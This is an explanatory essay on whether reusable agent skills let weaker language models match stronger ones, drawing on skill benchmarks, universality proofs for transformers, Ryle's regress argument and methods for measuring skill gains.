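# Capability floors: whether external skills replace ability in an AI model or only add to it

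## What a skill is, and what it means for a model to be too weak to use one

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program called an agent harness. The harness gives the model tools for reading files and running commands, carries out the actions the model chooses, and controls what text the model sees, including the results of those actions. A skill is a reusable procedure for a class of tasks, such as filling in PDF forms or repairing spreadsheets. It consists of written instructions, code or both, which the agent loads while it works. Loading a skill doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and because a skill is only a set of files, anyone can copy it from one agent to another.

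Skill authors increasingly write and test on the strongest models, as Lan, Wang and colleagues observe in *Skill Transfer* (2026), but cost often forces companies to run weaker ones. If a good procedure is most of what a task needs, a small model with a copy of the right skill can take over work that now goes to a large one. If the procedure only helps models that could already almost do the task, the skill will help least at companies running weaker models, which have the most reason to want it.

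### What the folder contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of a widely used format, requires a skill to be a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any form the author likes. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and materials such as templates.

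The model reads a skill in stages because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At startup, the harness shows the model the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each. When a task seems to match a description, the model opens the full SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files in the folder only when a step requires them.

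Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how its model Claude uses a PDF skill to fill in a form. Claude matches the user's request to the skill's description, opens SKILL.md, and follows a reference there to a second file, forms.md. The skill's folder also contains a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF form. Claude can run the script without reading it or the PDF into its context, and the script works the same way every time.

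Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights of one particular model through further training. A tool gives the agent a single operation, such as a web search. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* that a search tool carries no guidance on when searching is better than relying on memory, or on how to check the results; that guidance belongs in a skill. A prompt is closer to a skill, and many skills are little more than good prompts in a folder, but a prompt alone has no description to help an agent find it when a suitable task comes up. Researchers still use the term "skill" loosely. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) counts six different things that papers call skills, including small sets of trained weights, which are a form of fine-tuning and not skills in the sense used here.

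### Where the format came from

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential skill library for a language model. The agent played the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write small programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. Once a program had worked, the agent stored it under a short description, and for each new task it searched the descriptions and retrieved the five closest matches. The library also helped AutoGPT, a different agent design, which completed none of four unfamiliar tasks on its own but, with the library, completed three of them at least once in three attempts. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the test shows that the skills transferred between harnesses but doesn't show whether a weaker model could use them.

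Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and released the format as an open standard on 18 December. Two days later, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was on the list of products that support it (Willison, 2025). *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), a test suite for skills, counted about two million skills across public repositories, marketplaces and partner lists, up from 37,000 in its own January 2026 count. It removed duplicates only within each source, so the true number of distinct skills is lower.

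### Devising a procedure and executing one

Working out how to do a task and doing it are separate abilities. A skill tells a model how to do the task, as a recipe does for a cook. A cook who could never have invented a soufflé may still be able to make one from a recipe, but another cook may fail with the same recipe.

A formal definition helps to show how much that leaves over. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, write a skill as

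S = (C, π, T, R)

where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy, T is the test for whether the work is finished, and R is the interface (name, inputs, outputs) through which an agent calls the skill. The policy takes what the agent currently observes, together with everything it has done so far, and returns the next action. When π is a program, a computer does that calculation. When π is prose, the model has to do it, by reading the instructions against the state of the actual file and deciding what they mean for the next move. A prose skill therefore relieves the model of devising the procedure and leaves it nearly all of the executing. Code moves part of the executing out of the model too.

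There is some evidence that models can follow considerably better procedures than they write themselves. Li and colleagues took three pairings of a strong model with its maker's own harness and had each agent write its own skills before attempting the SkillsBench tasks. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than those of the same agents without any skills, while skills curated by human experts raised pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Wrong content in the self-written skills was one cause of the drop, but the comparison is not clean, because some agents never found the skills they had written and the writing interfered with the task itself.

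In *Improving skill-creator*, Anthropic similarly distinguishes skills for things the base model cannot do, or cannot do consistently, from skills that put steps the model can already perform into a team's preferred order. The second kind, such as a skill for reviewing a confidentiality agreement against set criteria, assumes the model can carry out the steps well and is not meant for a model that cannot. A skill of the first kind can fix failures that come from not knowing the method. But if the model had a fair idea of the method and kept making mistakes in applying it, better instructions may change very little.

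### Repairing a spreadsheet

An office worker whose monthly sales workbook no longer adds up might ask an agent to fix the totals without changing the formatting. One of the agent's installed skills is for spreadsheets, and its instructions are sound: correct the faulty formulas, recalculate, and save the result under a new name.

First, the model has to choose the skill. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* offers a sample description for such a skill that mentions Excel files, tabular data, pivot tables and charts, but the worker wrote only that her totals were off. The model must then keep following the instructions, so that twenty commands later, with pages of cell values in its context, it still saves the file under a new name. It must also carry out each step correctly, which here means writing a formula that covers rows 2 to 31 and doesn't stop at row 30.

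The model must also notice errors. In one run recorded by Lan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini treated its check as complete once the workbook had recalculated without processing errors. It did not reopen the file to look at the cells it had edited, even though a formula can recalculate without errors and still give the wrong sum.

Finally, the model has to supply what the text leaves out. The worker's skill doesn't include an instruction to look over the sheet before changing it, because the author never thought it necessary. Such omissions are partly deliberate. Anthropic's guide tells authors to assume that "Claude is already very smart" and to cut whatever it would know anyway, though it also warns that a skill that suits Opus, the company's large model, may need more detail for the smaller Haiku. A failure at any of these points leaves the worker with a workbook that is still wrong, so the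 outcome alone does not show which ability was missing.

### Substitution, amplification and the floor

"Weak" and "strong" are relative terms. When two models attempt the same tasks without the skill, the weak model is the one that scores lower, and that score is its baseline.

A weaker model given a skill may match a stronger model without one, gain little or almost nothing, or do worse than before. In the SkillsBench runs of Li and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 passed 18.1% of tasks without skills and 34.9% with them, slightly more than the 32.7% that the stronger GLM 5.1 passed without skills. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved only from 16.0% to 20.1%. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that Nemotron models barely benefited. When Lan and colleagues gave Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill to GPT-5.4 mini, its pass rate on 200 spreadsheet tasks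 fell from 48.0% to 39.5%, while the full-size GPT-5.4's rose from 59.0% to 67.5%.

Substitution means that a skill gives a weak model a success rate that otherwise needs a stronger model. Amplification means that a skill helps stronger models more than weaker ones, which widens the gap between them. One set of skills can do both. With the same skills available to both models, the weaker one, MiniMax M2.7, caught up with the score GLM 5.1 had without them. But GLM 5.1's pass rate also rose, to 58.4%, and the gap between the two models grew from 14.6 points to 23.5.

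| SkillsBench pass rate | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gap between them | 14.6 points | 23.5 points | |

Which of the two facts matters depends on the decision. A company that wants to replace a large model with a small one plus a folder of skills cares about substitution, and here it would get roughly what it hoped for. Someone who wants a shared library to narrow the differences between its users would be disappointed by the gains in points, although the weak model gained slightly more as a multiple of its baseline. The match also needs some caution, because the margin of 2.2 points is about two tasks out of 87, and equal pass rates do not mean that the two models pass the same tasks.

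*Learning by Doing* (2026) reports skills substituting for ability to a greater extent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using skills from a stronger model's verified runs, passed 56.8% to 58.3% of a set of enterprise tasks, while the single run of the stronger model that served as its teacher passed 52.8%. The system is meant to save an agent from re-solving problems that another has already solved, so the result is better evidence about repeated work than about new problems.

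The capability floor is the level of base ability below which a model gets no dependable gain from a given skill, though it may occasionally have a lucky run. A model that gains nothing from a skill is not necessarily below the floor, because it may already know what the skill teaches. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, found that skills did not help with one group of subtasks that amounted to pulling figures from company filings and doing simple arithmetic. The agents could already do this with a query tool.

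### Why no model has a floor of its own

The same model can be above the floor for one skill and below it for another, so the results don't support calling a model too weak for skills in general. With the spreadsheet skill, Lan and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 mini improve from 15.5% to 25.5% while GPT-5.4 mini got worse. But with a pair of data-analysis skills, GPT-4.1 mini fell from 74.7% to 68.7% and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 77.3% to 81.3%. The data-analysis changes amount to only nine and six questions out of 150, so they deserve less weight than the spreadsheet ones.

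The spreadsheet result also fits poorly with the idea of a floor because the model with the much lower baseline was the one that gained. *FinSkillBench* similarly found that skills raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.405 but the newer GPT-5.4's by only 0.091. The base ability in the definition is best understood as ability at what a particular skill demands, and a model's general ranking is at best a rough guide to that.

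The floor also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from the SkillsBench skills in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 11.1 points from the same skills in OpenHands, another harness. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared nine combinations of model and harness, and on 32 of 87 tasks the same skills produced a gain in one combination and a loss in another. In one example, a task about scheduling exams, the agent was free to use simple rules of thumb, but the skills steered it towards integer programming, a heavier mathematical method. GPT passed all three of its runs with those skills, but an agent that cannot get integer programming to work could fail a task it would have managed without them.

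How much a skill appears to help also depends on the scoring rule. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on 842 professional tasks both loosely, by the share of requirements met, and strictly, with a pass only if every requirement was met. Under loose scoring, skills helped all the models by similar amounts, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. Under strict scoring, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19.2 points and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.8. A likely reason is that a skill that fixes one missed requirement turns a fail into a pass only if the agent already met all the others.

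## Why there must be a floor, and how low it could be

The floor depends on the skill, so an author might lower it by writing a more detailed skill, perhaps until almost any model could follow the text. The theory of computation suggests that the floor could drop very far this way, though an old argument in philosophy gives a reason to think it can't reach zero.

### One model, any program

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on the tape. A universal machine has no built-in rules for spreadsheets or tax returns. It carries out a few simple operations without mistakes, and the program supplies the rest. If a language model could follow a prompt the way a universal machine runs a program, a skill could supply everything except those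 few operations.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that this is possible for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Their theorem is about computable functions, meaning any mapping from inputs to outputs that some program can work out. There is a single transformer Γ, of finite size, such that for every computable function φ there is a prompt π_φ with

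readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

for every input x. Here tokenize turns the input into tokens, generate_Γ is the text that the transformer produces after the prompt and the input, and readout copies the answer out of that text.

In the theorem, the transformer has to execute what the prompt describes. The transformer is the same for all functions, and a finite network can't have memorised infinitely many of them. The prompt for a given function is the same for all inputs, and a finite prompt can't list the answers to infinitely many inputs. Tokenize and readout run too quickly to compute most functions themselves.

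The prompt in the proof is a program for a small machine with two tapes, whose cells hold 0 or 1, and a head on each tape that points at one cell. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: move a head left, move it right, write 0, write 1, jump to another instruction if the cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and halt. To add one to a number written as a row of 1s, for example, the machine could start at the leftmost 1 and run this program:

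1. Move the head right.
2. If the cell holds 1, go back to instruction 1.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.

For the number three, this takes eight steps. The transformer has no tapes, so it writes each step into its output and uses that record to work out where the heads are and what the cells contain. It needs this chain of thought. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a transformer with no intermediate steps cannot even compute parity (whether a string of any length has an odd or even number of 1s).

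The theorem is limited evidence about real models. Qiu and colleagues constructed the transformer by hand instead of training it, and they assumed exact arithmetic, so no step goes wrong. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but someone still has to write it by reducing the whole task to moves on two rows of 0s and 1s. A two-tape Turing machine with K working states becomes a program of 27K + 1 instructions. Even checking whether a string of brackets is balanced takes a few dozen instructions, so it would be impractical to write a skill for PDF forms this way.

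Running such a prompt can also be slow. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) discusses a different construction, which keeps the context window as short as possible but needs many steps of output for each step of the machine. That number grows with the memory the computation uses, and for many problems the total output is far longer than the reasoning that models produce in practice.

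Trained models can do some of this too. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a Lag system, an old model of computation in which a machine reads symbols at the front of a queue and adds new ones at the back. They showed that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, then found one system prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. They had the model always output its most probable token, so the same input gives the same output, and checking all 2,027 rules covers every step the machine could take.

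*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same for Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, with 1,857 rules. An automated search produced the prompt by repeatedly revising its wording based on the rules the model still got wrong. At each step the model received only this prompt and a short window of symbols, so it never had to keep track of a long computation itself. Both models are large, and neither result shows whether a much smaller model could do the same.

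### Why some ability has to come first

The argument against a floor of zero comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in an address he gave in 1945. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider the right rules or facts. His argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that doing anything well requires considering a rule and then applying it.
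2. Applying a rule is itself something that a person can do well or badly.
3. By the supposition, applying the rule well requires a further rule about how to apply it.
4. The further rule also needs applying, which requires yet another rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could ever begin. But people do act well, so the supposition is false, and they must apply some rules without considering any others.

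Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly. He might not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or might not see how it applies to the position on the board. Giving him maxims about when to use the others would leave him with the same problem.

In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) illustrates the regress with instruction manuals, which are similar to prose skills. To follow assembly instructions, a person has to know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use them. If that knowledge also had to come from instructions, the person would need instructions for applying those. Similarly, someone writing the spreadsheet skill can add a line telling the model to include the last row in the formula, and another explaining how to find the last row, but the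 model still has to apply each new line.

Lewis Carroll had made the point about logic fifty years earlier in his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing (B), but he won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles gets him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't conclude Z, so Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. Months later they have passed a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. A reasoner has to draw the conclusion himself, however many premises he is given.

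Philosophers still dispute what the regress proves about human knowledge. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They object that Ryle's regress needs two assumptions that are never true together: that doing something requires knowing how to do it, and that using knowledge requires a separate act of contemplating it. People digest food without knowing how to, so the first assumption holds only for intentional actions. If contemplating is an intentional action, the second assumption is false, because people clearly use knowledge without it, as when someone opens a door without thinking about the handle. If contemplating just happens, as digestion does, it requires no know-how and the regress ends there.

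This objection may well rescue the view Ryle was attacking, and Noë (2005), in *Against Intellectualism*, does not defend Ryle's own version of the regress argument, though he suggests that a successful one lies nearby. But the important point still holds for skills, because the objection stops the regress by allowing that people put knowledge to use automatically, with no further instruction. A model that could not do the same would get nothing from a skill. The objection that people rarely contemplate rules also has less force here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that by "knowledge-that" Ryle meant actually considering propositions. An agent working from a prose skill does have the rules in front of it and has to apply them.

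The regress is compatible with the proofs about universal machines. A computer's processor adds because of how it was built, without looking up a rule for adding, so the regress stops there. A model must also have some ability already, but in principle it could be as little as carrying out seven kinds of instruction reliably and in the right order. A model with so little ability would need a far longer text with far more steps, and it could make a mistake at any of them.

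Ryle also thought that rules are "helpful only to the half-trained", because an expert no longer needs them and a complete beginner can't use them. That would make skills most useful to models of middling ability. *FinSkillBench* found that skills didn't help agents with figures they could already look up, which fits this idea. But Ryle was writing about people, and we can't tell from his remark where the middle is for any given model.

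### What trained models do with a procedure in the prompt

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested models on tag systems, which are close relatives of Lag systems. The model gets a queue of symbols and a rule for each symbol. At each step it looks at the first symbol, adds the symbols from its rule to the end of the queue, and deletes the first two symbols in the queue. If the queue is B A E E C and the rule for B is to add D, the next queue is E E C D. The prompt contains the whole procedure, and no outside knowledge helps.

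Each model attempted 100 such systems, for up to 30 steps each, and passed only if it got every step right. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, or weights, struggled with even the first step. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 94. The models in between did not line up with their scores on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Model | Tag systems passed, of 100 | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
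| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 6.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 7 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 92.0% |

o3-mini was among the best at the competition problems and among the worst at following the rules. Its result may partly reflect the default limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which is a disadvantage for models that reason at length. Wu and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.88) between tag-system results and an average of three reasoning tests, but the twelve models in their correlation analysis don't include o3-mini or DeepSeek-V3, two of the clearest exceptions. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

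Llama 4 Maverick executed all 1,857 rules of a universal machine, but it failed this test 81 times out of 100. On the universal machine, it had a prompt that a search had tuned to its mistakes, and an outside program fed it one step at a time. In this test, it had an ordinary prompt and had to write out up to 30 steps in one answer. How well the model follows rules can therefore depend on the setup, and most skills put it in a situation closer to this test.

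More recent experiments with arithmetic also show that a model can have the whole procedure and still fail to carry it out. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models without tools. Each model was given two numbers and a list of steps, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. On average, the first answer was correct 63% of the time for 5-step procedures and 20% for 95-step procedures. Accuracy dropped by more than 55 points for some models, even one as large as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could refer to values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one.

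Many of the failures had causes other than arithmetic errors. Between the shortest and longest procedures, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, and models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure had. But the test is more demanding than most real skills. Some multiplication results ran to more than 190 digits, and models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. An agent with a calculator would avoid much of this difficulty. Panda and colleagues also ran each test only once and included no commercial frontier models.

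*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models execute finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed set of states and move between them according to a table. Larger models did better on short runs but remained unstable on long ones. Besides length, models often struggled to find the right rule among many, more than to keep track of many states. Ryle's chess player, who knew every maxim but couldn't pick the one he needed, had the same trouble.

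A model may also have habits that a skill's text has to override. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open models a program and the formal rules of its language, then asked them to detect errors and name the rule each error broke. The models tended to rely on their training instead of the rules in the prompt, and they did especially badly when the rules disguised familiar keywords or swapped their meanings. An earlier benchmark, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), reached the conclusion in its title. A company could run into the same problem if its skill redefines a common term, for example by starting a financial quarter in February, even with a model that follows more conventional instructions well.

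The theory establishes only that the floor is above zero and could in principle be very low. Where it lies for a particular model and skill has to be measured, and can depend on details that look minor. Wu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tag systems, changing only one number in the instructions, which set how many symbols to delete at each step. The model's performance was steady from two to nine, declined beyond ten, and was close to zero past fifteen.

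## How to test whether a skill substitutes or amplifies

A test needs the success rates of a weak model and a strong model, each with and without the skill. If a company knows only that the skill raised the weak model's success rate from 20% to 40%, it can't tell whether that model has caught up with the strong one, which may have gone from 50% to 75% with the same skill.

### Setting up the runs

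All four sets of runs should use the same tasks and harness, and each run should start from a clean copy of the files. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a test of skills for software engineering, gives two agents the same request in identical containers (sealed-off software environments), and only one agent has the skill.

The tester also has to decide how the agent gets the skill. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* the harness loads the full text at the start of the prompt, whereas an agent in ordinary use has to find the skill among others. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) compares three conditions: no skill, skills hand-picked for the task, and a library from which the harness chooses. The difference in performance between the first two is the most that the skills could contribute, and the difference between the last two is the performance lost by having to search. It makes sense to start with hand-picked skills when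 looking for a capability floor, because a model that gains nothing from the right skill won't gain from a better search for it.

It is safer to compare all the runs, and to report separately how often the agent opened the skill, than to leave out the runs in which it never did. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of such tests, explains that agents may open skills more often on some tasks than on others, so leaving runs out can make the two groups being compared differ in task difficulty.

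The agent's other skills also have to stay the same. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) gives the example of a rule for verifying results, which may be harmless alone but cause trouble alongside another rule that already performs the same check. For a large library, the paper randomly includes or omits each skill over many runs, then compares the average results with and without it. Each model needs its own experiment, because the same library can affect different models differently.

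Even a useless skill makes the prompt longer, and that alone could change the result. *SkillCenter* (2026) therefore includes a placebo of three irrelevant skills of matching length. Skills found by keyword search never did better than the placebo. The one skill that a task needed made a decisive difference, but only where the model lacked the knowledge in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their SkillsBench tests have no such control, so part of the gain there could come from the extra text.

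### Repeating the runs

A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), agents attempted every task five times with each set of skills and five or ten times without any. Each task counted equally, and runs that hit a limit counted as ordinary attempts. But some of the runs without skills were older than the rest, and the provider could have changed the model in the meantime. Running both conditions in the same week avoids that problem.

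The score should be the average over all attempts, because a skill can improve the best result while making the model less reliable. In a case that Li cites, skills transferred to Qwen models raised the chance of at least one success in four attempts but lowered the average success rate.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* uses a sign-flip test to judge whether a gain is more than chance. Each skill has ten requirements, and each gives one difference between the scores with and without the skill. If the skill did nothing, every difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Ten differences can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, and the test counts how many of these would put the average at least as far from zero as the observed average. If fewer than 5% do, the skill probably has an effect. Ten differences are too few to detect most small effects, so a skill labelled "ineffective" may still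 have a small effect.

Choosing when to use a skill based on test results can also make a skill with no effect appear to help. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), a reanalysis of SkillsBench, gives an example. Suppose a model passes a task 70% of the time, with or without the skill. In three runs without the skill, it passes all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.34. A rule that uses the skill only where the model doesn't already pass every time would then leave the skill off and record a score of 100%, which is 30 points too high. On average, the rule appears to gain 0.34 × 30, or about 10 points. On the recorded SkillsBench runs, rules for when to load a skill appeared to gain 2 to 3 points, but none showed a reliable gain on runs that weren't used to make the choice.

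A company can easily make a similar mistake. If it collects the tasks its small model failed once and retries them with a skill, the model will pass some simply because it had a second attempt.

### Keeping the answers out of the skill

If a skill contains the answers to the test, any model that can copy them will pass. The weak model will then seem to match the strong one, and the skill will appear to substitute for ability.

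For SkillsBench, Li and colleagues forbid skills from containing a test task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact sequence of commands. An automated check looks for violations, and human reviewers then look for other shortcuts. A skill can still be tailored to its task. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of an earlier version of the benchmark, found that in every case it examined, the task's author had also submitted the skill file. One task asked about hedge fund holdings in two particular quarters of 2025, and its skill included a script for comparing exactly those quarters. The script didn't contain the answer, but it was plainly written for that task.

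The critique suggests having a different person, who knows only the general type of task, write the skill. Li and colleagues state in the current version of their paper that contributors write skills independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or earlier experience.

What counts as a leak also depends on the claim. Skills made from solutions to the same tasks, as in the enterprise test in *Learning by Doing*, are acceptable for a claim about repeated work but not for one about new work. The paper's second experiment used new tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Skills from Qwen3-8B's training games raised the model's success in unfamiliar rooms by 32.6 points from a weak starting level.

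The scoring can favour the skill even when the skill contains no answers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, AI agents write the tasks from the text of the skill, and a grader scores each solution on two lists, one for whether it does the job and one for whether it follows the skill's preferences. For a skill about the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the second list includes points for checking the user's identity with one exact command. An agent without the skill could lose those points even if its script worked. A tester should keep the two scores separate, because a gain on the first list suggests that the skill supplied something the agent lacked, while a gain on the second may mean only that the agent changed its habits.

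### Four measures of gain

Suppose a weak model passes 20% of tasks without a skill (w₀) and 40% with it (w₁), while a strong model passes 50% without it (s₀) and 75% with it (s₁).

| Measure | Formula for the weak model | Weak model | Strong model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | w₁ − w₀ | 20 | 25 | How many more tasks in every 100 succeed? |
| Ratio of success rates | w₁ / w₀ | 2.0 | 1.5 | How many times as many tasks succeed? |
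| Normalized gain | (w₁ − w₀) / (1 − w₀) | 25% | 50% | What share of the failures disappears? |
| Share of the gap closed | (w₁ − w₀) / (s₀ − w₀) | 67% | does not apply | How close does the weak model get to the strong model without the skill? |

The first three measures use the same formulas for the strong model, with s in place of w. Which model the skill helped more depends on the measure, since it helped the weak model more by the ratio and the strong model more by the other two. Amplification is judged by the gap in points, which grew from 30 to 35 here. Substitution requires the share of the gap closed to reach 100%, and it was 67%.

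Li and colleagues took normalized gain from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of introductory physics courses. The measure accounts for the fact that a model already at 90% cannot gain more than 10 points, however good the skill is.

Studies that use different measures can seem to disagree when their results are similar. Li's survey found several papers that report larger relative gains for weaker models, but it treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the papers define gain differently and use different harnesses. Publishing all four success rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they need. It also avoids a misunderstanding that *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) warns about. After an upgrade to a stronger model, the gain from a skill can shrink even though the agent completes more tasks, because the new model needs less help.

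### Eight models on 842 tasks

SkillForgeBench, by Li and colleagues, provides some of the most direct evidence for amplification. The team, which is not the one behind SkillsBench, collected more than 50,000 public skills, selected detailed ones from five fields, and built one task around each of 842 skills, using real documents from the web. All eight models ran in the OpenHands harness.

In one task, the agent receives government statistics, industry web pages and mining company reports on nickel, and must produce eight files that analyse Indonesia's share of the world's supply and the effect of a possible change in export policy. The finished files are checked against ten completion requirements. For example, the agent must calculate Indonesia's share from mined nickel and state explicitly that a quota figure is missing. Another seven process requirements cover how the agent works, but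 the comparison with and without skills uses only the completion requirements.

GPT-5.5 judged whether each agent had met each requirement. Loose scores give credit for each requirement met, and strict scores give credit only for meeting them all. Li and colleagues published the scores and the gains in points, but not the ratios and normalized gains in the last two columns, which follow from the scores by division.

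| Model | Loose score, without → with skill | Strict score, without → with skill | Strict gain in points | Ratio | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% → 85.7% | 21.7% → 40.9% | 19.2 | 1.9 | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9% → 84.1% | 20.0% → 36.8% | 16.8 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3% → 81.5% | 15.0% → 28.5% | 13.5 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Tencent Hy3 | 73.9% → 80.9% | 14.0% → 27.3% | 13.3 | 2.0 | 15% |
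| Kimi K2.6 | 72.2% → 78.1% | 11.2% → 20.1% | 8.9 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.8% → 79.2% | 8.9% → 18.4% | 9.5 | 2.1 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% → 70.0% | 6.8% → 12.6% | 5.8 | 1.9 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.6% → 71.7% | 5.3% → 13.3% | 8.0 | 2.5 | 8% |

The loose gains are similar for all eight models, but the strict gains are much larger for the strongest ones. Li and colleagues conclude that skills mainly amplify the performance of strong models, because following a skill's guidance requires strong internal knowledge.

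Measured in points, the skills clearly amplified ability, since the gap between Opus and Haiku grew from 14.9 to 28.3. But the ratio between them barely changed, with Opus passing about 3.2 times as many tasks as Haiku both with and without skills. Most of the models roughly doubled their strict scores, whatever level they started from.

Li and colleagues support their view with a correlation of 0.97 between a model's strict score without skills and its gain in points. But if a skill doubled every model's score, each gain would equal the starting score and the correlation would be 1. We would therefore expect a correlation this high if the skills multiplied all scores by about the same number.

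Qwen's ratio of 2.5 is too uncertain to show that the weakest model benefited most. It is based on a rise from about 45 tasks to 112, and Li and colleagues do not report repeating any of the runs. If the two conditions were separate samples of tasks, the 95% range for the ratio would be about 1.8 to 3.5, overlapping Opus's range of 1.6 to 2.2.

The same table also shows substitution. With skills, Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.5% of tasks and Hy3 passed 27.3%, both more than the 21.7% Opus passed without them. Haiku with skills passed 12.6%, still fewer than Sonnet without them, and closed only 39% of its gap to Opus. So skills could make up for the difference between models of fairly similar strength, but not between Haiku and Opus. The pattern also varied by field. On technology tasks, Haiku gained 4.3 points, the same as GLM-5.2 and more than Sonnet's 2.7.

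### Why strict scoring spreads the models apart

Equal progress on single requirements can produce very unequal progress on whole tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that every task has eight requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p. It then completes the whole task with probability p⁸.

| | Chance of meeting one requirement | Chance of meeting all eight | Gain in points |
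|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.80 → 0.86 | 16.8% → 29.9% | 13 |
| Weak model | 0.64 → 0.70 | 2.8% → 5.8% | 3 |

The chances of meeting a single requirement are close to the loose scores of Opus and Haiku. Both models improve by the same six points on each requirement, yet the strong model gains more than four times as many completed tasks. This is because correcting one mistake completes a task only if the other seven requirements are already met. The chance of that is 0.80⁷, or about 21%, for the strong model and 0.64⁷, or about 4%, for the weak one. A strong model can therefore gain far more under strict scoring without being any better at following the skill. Long procedures are risky for the same reason, since each step is another chance to fail.

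Requirements in real tasks are not independent, because an agent that misreads a source document may miss several at once, and some tasks are easier throughout. If requirements were independent, Opus's loose score of 85.7% would mean full success on about 46% of tasks with five requirements and 21% of tasks with ten. Its actual strict score was 48.4% on tasks with up to five requirements and 40.7% on tasks with ten or more, so its misses must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Haiku's strict score dropped much further, from 26.3% to 6.5%.

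If the number of requirements partly explains Haiku's small gain, its gain should be closer to Opus's on tasks with fewer requirements, and it is. On tasks with up to five requirements, skills added 11.2 points for Haiku and 22.6 for Opus, so Haiku gained about half as much. With ten or more, they added 3.7 and 16.6 points, so Haiku gained less than a quarter as much. However, tasks with few requirements may differ in kind from tasks with many, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

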